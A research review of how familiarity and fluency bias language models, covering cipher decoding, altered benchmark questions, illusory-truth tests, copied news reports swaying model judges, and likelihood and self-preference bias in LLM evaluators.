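*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) suggests that knowing a rule is not enough for a model to apply it reliably. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write out the table of letter substitutions for a Caesar cipher before using it. Nearly all of its tables were usable, and every usable one was correct. Yet GPT-4o handled only 10% of ordinary English texts correctly with a shift of 6, compared with 80% with the more common shift of 3.

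They also compared ordinary English with nonsense words, using 25 texts of each kind. Without the table, GPT-4o decoded all of the ordinary texts at a shift of 3 but only 28% of the nonsense ones. For encoding, the figures were 64% and 4%. A preference for probable answers can hardly explain the encoding gap, because an encoded text is gibberish whether or not the original made sense. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. Familiarity can evidently help in more than one way, and a low score on unusual text doesn't by itself show which kind was missing.

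### Whether reasoning models still show the effect

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them to reach correct answers as well as to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-preview did much better than the older models on many tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens in its hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable, which suggests that those cases were harder for it.

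Task rarity had a smaller effect. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task, but some of its scores were close to 100%, leaving little room for a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did worse in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. With improbable sentences, it also did worse on a cipher with a shift of 12 than on one with the more common shift of 13.

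They suggest two reasons why the effect might persist. The model still writes its intermediate steps by predicting text, so probable wording may influence them. And if it generates several lines of reasoning, it may be more likely to choose one that leads to a more plausible answer. Decoding with a short computer program would avoid both problems, because the program would treat all letters alike.

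The model in that study dates from September 2024, and newer reasoning models have since replaced it, so 47% is a poor guide to how well a current system would decode an improbable message. Accuracy may also stop being a useful measure, because a model that decodes every message correctly will show no gap in accuracy even if it uses more tokens to reach improbable answers. In one test, o1-preview formed words from the first letters of other words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second, rarer task. Repeating the tests on current models would therefore require harder texts or a comparison of how many tokens the models use.

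### Adding a second task

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) tested two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on a related cue, plausibility. The experiment examined whether models judge a sentence by its plausibility when they also have another task to do. A model might read that the bartender blended the cocktail, or that the cocktail blended the bartender, and then be asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. The grammar alone determines the answer, although only one of the two events is likely.

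Each model answered under three conditions. In the first, it received the unaltered sentence. In the second, numbers and symbols from addition problems appeared between the words, and the model had to ignore them. In the third, it had to solve the additions as well as answer the question. The third condition both makes the text harder to read and adds a task, so comparing it with the second helps to separate these effects.

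Of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to lose more accuracy on implausible sentences when they had to solve the additions than when they could ignore them. For o3-mini and o4-mini, the drop was statistically significant in four of the six sentence constructions, but it was small, and both models stayed close to 100% correct. Plausibility could therefore still affect reasoning models in 2025, though the effect was much smaller than o1-preview's gap on ciphers. The tasks are too different to say whether the smaller effect reflects progress.

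The other four models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3. They generally did worse on implausible sentences once the numbers appeared, and solving the additions made no clear further difference. The difficulty of reading the text seems to have been enough to lower their performance.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made many of their errors on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift". Reduced to its main words, this is "chef send friend gift", which sounds like an ordinary event. Emura and Sugawara infer that the models relied on the main words and general knowledge and gave less weight to the grammar. A small group of people showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy on implausible sentences was lower by 2.5 percentage points in the plain condition, 3.5 with numbers to ignore and 6.4 with additions to solve. But only 14 of the 33 people remained after exclusions,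 too few for a statistical test.

Relying on plausibility can be sensible when a reader is unsure of having read a sentence correctly. If a sentence says that a cocktail blended a bartender, general knowledge might make the reverse 99 times as likely. For a reader who gets word order right 99.9% of the time, the odds from reading alone are 999 to 1 in favor of the literal meaning, so it is still about 10 times as likely as the plausible one after accounting for general knowledge. If distraction lowers the reader's accuracy to 95%, the odds from reading alone fall to 19 to 1, and the plausible meaning becomes about 5 times as likely as the literal one. The reader gives plausibility the same weight in both cases, so it can have a larger effect under distraction without a change of strategy.

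This would be a good policy for ordinary text, where a sentence that seems to describe a cocktail blending a bartender probably contains a mistake, but it was a bad one for the experiment, where half the sentences were deliberately implausible. The prompt gave some indication of this, because it included a solved example in which a refrigerator painted a carpenter.

It is less clear that the models ran short of anything like human attention. The prompt in the third condition gave the additions priority over the question about the sentence, so a model that neglected the sentence may have been following instructions. The models also wrote out their sums before answering, which put more text between the sentence and the answer. Emura and Sugawara found the most errors with 30-digit numbers, but longer numbers make the additions harder and also lengthen this text, so either limited attention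 or the intervening text could explain the result. Asking for the answer about the sentence first, or giving both tasks equal priority, would help distinguish these explanations.

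## Familiar questions with a changed answer

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes replaced an unusual message with the ordinary sentence it resembled. A language model could make the same mistake with a whole question, answering the well-known version instead of the one in the prompt. To test for this, researchers take a question that probably appears many times in training data and change it so that the usual answer is wrong or the usual wording is gone. This deliberately creates a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is tested on.

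In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal, and the contestant then does better to switch. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep that the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door at random from the unchosen ones that hide sheep, and reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

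The contestant should now stay, but several models still answered "switch". If the contestant had first picked the ordinary sheep, the host would have revealed the prized one, so that case is ruled out. If the first pick was the prized sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one, but if it was the car, the host would have done so only half the time. The first pick is therefore twice as likely to be the prized sheep as the car, and staying wins the prized sheep two times in three.

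Avena and colleagues tested eight recent models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also retold other classic paradoxes as new stories with the same mathematical structure, and performance fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle anyway, so the comparison may understate how much recognition helps. But part of the drop may have occurred because unfamiliar stories are harder to interpret.

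### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, gave 23 models 2,382 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, then replaced the right option with "none of the above". In their example, a patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and a scan shows an inflamed appendix. With "appendicitis" gone, the remaining diagnoses are all wrong, so the model should choose "none of the above". Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The table shows four of them, including Jev, which scores the given options instead of writing text.

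| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Accuracy with "none of the above" in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 68.4% |
| Jev-1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 72.1% | 51.1% |

Du and colleagues also took a wider set of medical questions and relabelled and reordered the options without changing the answer. Gemma4-31B's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point either way, so a new layout alone probably doesn't explain its 16-point loss.

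The models in that study had to answer without reasoning first. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had earlier run a similar test with step-by-step reasoning. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and replaced the right option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was right in 68 of the questions.

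All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 63 right answers to 57, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29. The other reasoning model, o3-mini, had the second-smallest drop. Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a drop suggests that the models were matching familiar patterns.

Newer models make fewer of these errors, though they still make some. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 MedQA questions, removing either the right option or the case description. The prompt invited the models to abstain, but these three still picked a wrong option in 6% to 20% of cases.

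### Whether "none of the above" is hard in itself

A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by picking the best option, without establishing that the option is right. To choose "none of the above", it has to rule out every other option. Exam questions also nearly always list the right answer, so if a model's diagnosis is missing from the options, that is evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

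Suppose a model is 90% sure of appendicitis from the case alone and gives diverticulitis the other 10%, and that "none of the above" is right in only one in 20 questions that offer it. When the list includes diverticulitis but not appendicitis, the model should compare 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "none of the above" with 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for diverticulitis. Diverticulitis is about twice as likely, so the model would choose it even if it had not memorised the question. It would be relying on a regularity in how people write exams, which is usually a valid cue but misleads here.

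A test should therefore include questions where "none of the above" is available but wrong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added the option to 70 cases, 18 of which had no right diagnosis listed. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of those 18 cases and in none of the other 52, so it rarely used the option. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of the 18, but also in 32 of the 52 where the option was wrong. Laya would have looked better than GPT-6 Luna if the test had included only those 18 cases.

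Models also have this difficulty when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models multiple-choice questions about reading passages. They removed the right answer from 40% of the questions and included "none of these" as an option on every question. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong option on 10% of the questions whose right answer had been removed, and chose "none of these" on 18% of the questions that still had one. The other models also made both kinds of error.

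Making it easier for models to reject a question can also lead them to answer fewer valid questions correctly. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) altered 30 mechanics problems so that they had no physically possible solution. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, letting them label a problem "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

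A model can lose accuracy even when the familiar answer is still among the options. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) raised the number of options from five to ten on 981 questions, and GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. The options also appeared in a new order, and some of the added ones may have been defensible answers. The fall is about as large as those of Qwen3.8-27B and Jev in the medical test, so a drop of ten points doesn't by itself show that a model relied on a memorised answer.

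*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to avoid the unusual option. A language model rewrites the question so that a different listed option becomes right, while keeping the options the same and the difficulty similar. In the appendicitis case, the scan could show an inflamed gallbladder, which would make cholecystitis the right answer. A model that still chose appendicitis would be answering the original question. Researchers would need to check the rewriting model's judgement of difficulty, perhaps by giving both versions to doctors.

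### Mathematics problems where the usual method fails

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection based on American school competitions, and wrote two new versions of each. One version, a control for the effect of altering a question at all, has a different answer but can still be solved by the original method. The other changes few words but makes that method fail.

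In one original problem, ten people sit round a table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, three presenters are chosen in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders of each consecutive group meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the harder version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of its ten errors, it treated the problem as the original and answered 1/12.

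All 18 models did worse when the old method failed, while most changed much less when it still worked.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The middle column makes it unlikely that the two reasoning models at the top owed their scores to memorised answers, since every answer had changed. We can't tell how much of the drop in the last column comes from familiarity, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty, they would have needed new problems of equal difficulty that didn't resemble any well-known problem.

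On the harder versions, o1-mini gave the original problem's answer in 9 of its 60 errors, compared with none of its 14 errors on the versions where the old method still worked. For most models, fewer than one error in ten repeated the old answer. A model can also misapply a remembered method and reach a new wrong answer. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and estimated that memorisation in this broader sense caused 40% of o1-mini's errors (about eight of the 20) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (about five of the 20).

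Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt to make the original more prominent. GPT-4o then solved 41 of the harder problems it had previously got wrong, but missed 31 it had previously got right. They attribute the new errors to the misleading example. Some would probably have occurred anyway, since Claude's results on the table problem varied from one attempt to the next. Huang and colleagues could have measured how many by running the unchanged prompt twice.

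*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) altered problems by swapping the answer with a number in the question, without deliberately making them harder. If the original asks how many eggs are in three boxes of 12, the reversed problem could say that there are 36 eggs in boxes of 12 and ask for the number of boxes. The effect on 20 open models was mixed. Nemotron-32B fell from 71.3% to 43.8% on one collection, while Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.6% to 36.8% on another.

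Zhao and colleagues also counted how often models gave the original answer to the reversed problem. This happened 2.9% of the time on MATH-500, whose problems date from 2021, and 0.2% on AgentCoMa, whose problems date from 2026. Older problems have had more time to enter training data, so the difference is consistent with memorisation. But the collections contain different kinds of problems, and answers that are small whole numbers will match by chance more often. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

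### Memorised questions and a general pull towards the familiar

A model that has memorised a test question has an advantage on that question, but this advantage should mostly disappear on a new question about the same subject. If a model uses familiarity as a general cue, that would affect its answers to new questions too. The difference matters because developers can keep test questions out of the training data, but not everything that makes some answers more familiar than others.

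The MATH problems offer a partial test, because the collection is split into a training part and a test part. Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.1% of the original problems from the training part and 24.4% from the test part. On altered versions that needed the same method, it scored 35.4% and 26.1%, so the gap shrank by more than half. This suggests that the model had partly memorised particular problems. o1-mini showed no such advantage on the training part, yet it still lost 17 points on the test part when the problems were altered so that the old method failed. Unless it had also memorised the test part, its loss must have another cause, such as a habit of applying common methods or the greater difficulty of the altered problems.

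*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5 on medical questions about images, in which irrelevant options from other questions replaced the wrong ones. This removed familiar material but also made the questions easier. When GPT-5 could see the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected with less plausible alternatives. Without the image, it fell from 37.7% to 20%, which is chance with five options. The original wrong options must therefore have helped GPT-5 guess. It may have memorised which answer went with them, but it could also have used general clues in how exam writers choose wrong options.

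Researchers can swap a drug's brand name for its generic name without changing the answer to a question. If a question about a patient taking Tylenol says "acetaminophen" instead, the right treatment stays the same. In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues released RABBITS, a dataset for testing whether models handle both kinds of name equally well. The paper's title calls language models "surprisingly fragile to drug names". *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) reuses the dataset and describes 3,680 product names that experts had verified.

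A fall in accuracy after such a swap could mean that the model had memorised the question's original wording. It could also mean that the model couldn't match the drug's two names, or that its training data contained less about the drug under the new name. Testing name matching separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

Models can't have memorised answers about invented names. *What's in a Name?* (2026) gave models made-up words containing parts of real drug names, such as "tablecillin", which ends like "penicillin". Models tended to treat these words as real medicines and invent properties for them. They were more cautious with nonsense words that had no such ending. This is better evidence of a general familiarity cue than a drop in scores on a well-known exam, although only a few of the name parts had a stable effect. The cue is partly valid, because "-cillin" does indicate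 a class of antibiotics, but it doesn't show whether a particular drug exists.

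## Experiments that change only repetition or wording

Psychologists who study fluency usually keep a statement the same and change how they present it. Hasher and colleagues repeated statements, and Reber and Schwarz changed their colour. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by showing it a claim several times, or in different words, and checking whether it becomes more likely to call the claim true. Altering an exam question or inventing a drug name, by contrast, changes what the model has to answer.

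### Why a truth effect needs a control rating

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to 1,000 people and to a version of GPT-3, which they prompted as 1,000 separate participants. They wrote 100 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland". Each participant rated 32 of them from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). In a second round, participants rated 32 statements, half of them repeated from the first. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the second prompt began with the earlier statements and GPT-3's ratings of them.

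The three other scales serve as controls. Repetition might make a model give higher numbers in general, or rate anything familiar more favourably, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Either would raise other ratings along with truth ratings. If truth ratings rise and importance ratings don't, those explanations become much less likely.

Griffin and colleagues compared each statement's average rating when it was new with its average when it was repeated, and fitted a straight line:

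repeated rating = new rating + offset + tilt × (new rating − 3.5)

The offset is the rise for a statement that starts at the midpoint of the scale, 3.5. On the truth scale, it was 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. The tilt was negative for both, so statements that already seemed true rose less. With GPT-3's tilt of −0.18, a statement that started at 5 would rise by 0.27. The offsets on the other three scales were not significantly different from zero for either people or GPT-3.

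These figures cover statements that participants had first rated on a scale other than truth. When participants rated truth in both rounds, repetition had no significant effect. People may have wanted to be consistent, but GPT-3 could have copied its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt.

### Repetition in a simulated news feed

GPT-3 is now obsolete, and its result does not hold for all newer models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) reused the 100 statements with four small models, each playing a social media user. The model saw five feeds of four posts each and chose whether to reshare, comment on or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on one of the four scales.

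Bouleimen and colleagues ran every statement three times with each of ten sets of surrounding posts. They also tested three of the models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. This produced 336,000 ratings, a quarter of them for repeated statements. The table shows the average difference in ratings between repeated and new statements, in points on the seven-point scale.

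| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Qwen's truth ratings rose the most of the four models, but its importance ratings rose even more, so Bouleimen and colleagues attribute the change to mere exposure. Without the control scales, Qwen would have seemed to show the clearest truth effect. GPT-5-nano showed no significant change in truth or importance and rated repeated statements as less interesting. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but lower on every other scale.

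Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma clearly shows the pattern found in people, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Much of the rise was general, though, since its sentiment and importance ratings also went up by more than half a point. Part of the difference between truth and the other ratings may come from where they started. In a separate analysis that fitted the same kind of line as Griffin and colleagues, a statement that began at the midpoint rose by about 0.9 points for truth and by 0.8 to 0.9 for importance. The effect may therefore be less specific to truth than Gemma's averages suggest.

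The 336,000 ratings also amount to fewer independent observations, because the three runs of each feed gave practically identical ratings and temperature made no significant difference. The surrounding posts, however, accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the differences between the statements, so an experiment with a single feed could easily have given a misleading result.

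The models also responded to the feeds containing the repeated statement. In a sample conversation from Bouleimen and colleagues, the model reshares the claim twice and then rates it "possibly true". A model that has already reshared a claim may rate it higher because that is consistent with its earlier replies. Having the model only read the feeds would separate this effect from that of repetition.

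### When repetition is evidence

Seeing the same post five times adds no evidence that it is true, but three news reports of the same event might, if the reporters gathered their information separately. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone reports it, and a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then makes the odds that the claim is true 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three independent reports make them 27 to 1, or 96%. If the second and third reports are reprints of the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, unless the editors who reprinted the story checked it themselves.

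In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right. When each source had one table, most models preferred a government agency or a newspaper to a private person or a social media user. They then pitted social media against a government agency, tried three ways of adding support for the social media answer, and measured how much its probability changed.

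- Two users each posted the same table. The shift averaged 34 percentage points.
- One table named both users as its sources. The shift averaged 6 points.
- One user posted the same table twice. The shift averaged 30 points.

Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it moved the models almost as much as two users posting separately, and it was enough to make all 13 models prefer the social media answer. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, even though a second user could be real evidence. The models seem to have responded mainly to the repeated text. Telling them to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences.

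Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table was repeated. This training, together with a prompt about credibility, cut the shift from 33 points to 7 when government and social media sources conflicted. They tested only short forced choices between equally plausible facts, and the models could not reason before they answered.

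### How model judges treat copied reports

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked four model judges whether claims about invented people were true. The judges could not know the answers from training, and without a report they accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each judge accepted after reading news reports from invented outlets. The note in the last column told the judge that all the reports were reprints of one news agency article.

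| Judge | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

Believing a single report may not be a mistake, since the judges had no other evidence and accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The large rise in acceptance from one report to three identical ones in Llama and phi4 is more clearly a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise was not statistically significant when it had to answer true or false, but when it could also answer "unsure", it called 11% of the false claims true after one report and 59% after three copies.

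Llama and phi4 accepted fewer false claims with ten copies than with three. With ten, Llama accepted 44% and phi4 50%, although some of phi4's replies ran past the length limit and counted as rejections. Llama also accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, whereas in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, a repeated table from a single user swayed every model, including a 3B version of Llama 3.2. This may be because a model judging a claim can reject it however often it appears, while a model choosing between two tables must accept one.

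Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more false claims when the three reports used different words, while Llama accepted fewer. Different wording can suggest that reporters worked separately, but it is easy to fake because a language model can rewrite an article in seconds.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used information about where the reports came from. It accepted almost none of the false claims when a table listed the same wire story as the source of every report, even without an instruction to treat the reports as one. But it still accepted 36% of the false claims when the reports were worded differently and came with a note that they were rewrites of one story. The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4.

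Judges that read the news would often encounter this problem. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles closely matched an article from another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matches, 82% came from copying or sharing, mostly through news agencies or papers with the same owner.

One remedy is to remove the copies before the judge reads the reports. In a simulated stream of news, showing the judge only one report from each group of near-copies lowered the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. The share of truths accepted fell by an average of at most 4.2 points. But the program found near-copies by comparing wording, and it missed all 200 articles that a language model had rewritten.

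### Repetition in the prompt and in training data

All of these experiments put the repeated claim in the prompt, where it affects only the current conversation and doesn't change the model's parameters. The model can compare the copies and read any note about the source as it answers. Repeated text in training can change the parameters and so affect every later conversation. By then the model can't compare the copies, and it may have learned the claim without learning who made it or how many reporters confirmed it. A judge that handles copies well in a prompt could therefore still have learned a false claim in training because many websites reprinted it.

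Griffin and colleagues considered exposing GPT-3 to their statements by training it further on them, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like reading a statement a few minutes before rating it. Metales and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that did repeat claims in training. In it, Churina and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models further on text with growing shares of false claims, and the models' beliefs changed much more often as the share grew. The experiment did not compare copied claims with independently reported ones.

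### Interrupting a chain of reasoning

Repeating a claim makes its wording more predictable, but it also gives the model more text in favour of the claim. Researchers can test fluency more directly by keeping the claim the same and changing how smoothly the text around it reads. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did this with the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

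The first test used unaltered reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. As a judge of its own answers, it passed 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge, passed 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, so it seems to have found mistakes in the reasoning. But stronger judges did not always become stricter. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4% of its answers right, and GPT-4o's pass rate on them rose from 52.8% to 91.6% when it could read the reasoning.

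Tu and colleagues then inserted four true statements, unrelated to the question, at the beginning or end of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Two were that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days and that adults have 206 bones. In other versions they made the statements false, for example by giving the Earth a 100-day orbit. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted on a set where 44.8% were right.

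| Judge | Unaltered reasoning | True statements at start | True statements at end | False statements at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

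All six judges passed fewer answers when the reasoning opened with the true statements, although Llama3-8B changed little. Tu and colleagues conclude that the natural fluency of reasoning is a key factor in why judges accept wrong answers. When the opening statements were false, most judges passed even fewer answers, but the further drop was usually smaller. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B passed slightly more answers with false statements than with true ones.

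However, the insertions changed relevance as well as fluency. Each inserted sentence is easy to read but jarring because it has nothing to do with the question. If an explanation of who sang a song began with the number of bones in the body, a sensible listener might wonder whether the rest was reliable. The prompt asked judges to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, so a change to "uncertain" didn't necessarily mean that a judge rated the answer as wrong. For most judges, the insertions had less effect at the end of the reasoning, perhaps because it had already reached its conclusion.

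A lower pass rate can also reflect better or worse judgment. Qwen3-8B's pass rate of 61.0% was closer to the true share of right answers than its rate of 91.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1.0%, so it must have failed to endorse nearly all of the right answers. To isolate fluency, an experimenter could rewrite the reasoning in clumsier sentences without changing any step, then confirm that its perplexity had risen. If pass rates fell as much as they did with the insertions, fluency would be a much better explanation.

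### Changing only the dialect

Translating a text from one dialect of English into another changes its words and grammar but should keep its meaning. Standard English is far more common in print than African American English, which has its own consistent rules. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in the two dialects, some translated by machine and some written by people. Developers train reward models to predict which answers people will prefer, then use them to train other models.

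The reward models frequently gave lower scores to the texts in African American English, and their accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for those texts. Changing the dialect comes closer to changing only the wording than inserting facts about the Earth and the human skeleton does. Machine translation can still introduce mistakes or awkward phrases that a speaker of the dialect would not use, so the human-written pairs are an important check. But the lower scores don't show whether the reward models penalised unpredictable wording or had learned to penalise the dialect itself from the human ratings in their training data.

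*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides evidence about predictability. All six models tested preferred to continue a text in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English, and differences in sentence structure affected this preference most. This preference about what to write next may not carry over to scoring. To connect the two findings, researchers would need to measure the perplexity of each version under the model that scores it, and check whether the pairs with the largest difference in perplexity also have the largest difference in score.

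## Audits of models as judges

An audit of a model judge looks for patterns in the judge's verdicts on a set of unaltered answers. To test whether a judge overrates predictable text, researchers compute each answer's likelihood under the judge, then check whether likelier answers get higher scores than they deserve. The hard part is working out what score an answer deserves. A reply full of spelling mistakes is both unlikely and bad, so even an excellent judge would tend to give likelier text higher scores.

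A language model writes text to which it assigns high probability, so it can usually predict its own wording more easily than another model's. If judges overrate predictable text, they should overrate their own answers and those of models that write like them. A developer who used one company's model to rank models from several companies, including that one, could then favour that company by accident.

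### The first audits

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the name "likelihood bias" to a tendency to score likely text higher than people do and unlikely text lower. They measured it with a correlation:

bias score = ρ(log-likelihood of the text, judge's score − human score)

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and uses only the order of the values. Ohi and colleagues rescaled the two sets of scores to the same mean and range before subtracting. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of quality, so a judge that rewarded likely text only as much as people did would have a bias score near zero.

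GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B judged both English sentences written from database records and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.38 on the sentences written from records and 0.43 on the corrections, while Llama 2's scores were 0.17 and 0.21. On the sentences written from records, both judges were most biased when they rated relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2). GPT-3.5 was least biased when it rated fluency (0.26), which makes sense because likelihood is a better cue to fluency than to whether a sentence fits its record.

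To correct the bias, the researchers rescaled likelihood and the gap between the judge's and human scores, each to a range of −1 to 1. They then added the two and picked the eight examples whose sums were furthest from zero. These were high-likelihood sentences that the judge had overrated or low-likelihood sentences that it had underrated. With these examples and their human scores in the prompt, Llama 2's bias on the database task fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.38 to 0.32, although both changes just missed statistical significance. The correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The earlier prompt also had eight examples, but they were chosen at random, so the improvement came from the choice of examples. Few of the changes on the grammar task were significant.

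As written, the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole text, which falls with every added token, so a judge that rated short sentences higher than people do would also get a positive bias score.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found a similar pattern in ratings of news summaries and called it familiarity bias. Summaries that human experts rated 2 out of 5 for coherence had a mean perplexity of 6.80, and those they rated 5 had a mean of 6.36. For GPT-4's ratings, the means were much further apart, at 8.15 and 5.34. Part of this difference may come from how GPT-4 used the scale, since a judge that gives fewer top marks will give them to a more select group. But GPT-4 also gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, while the experts' ratings showed no such trend.

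In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first released in 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri connected familiarity to self-preference. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two chatbots, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. They measured self-preference as how often a judge agreed with people when people preferred its own reply, minus how often it agreed when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, which gave it the highest score, 0.520.

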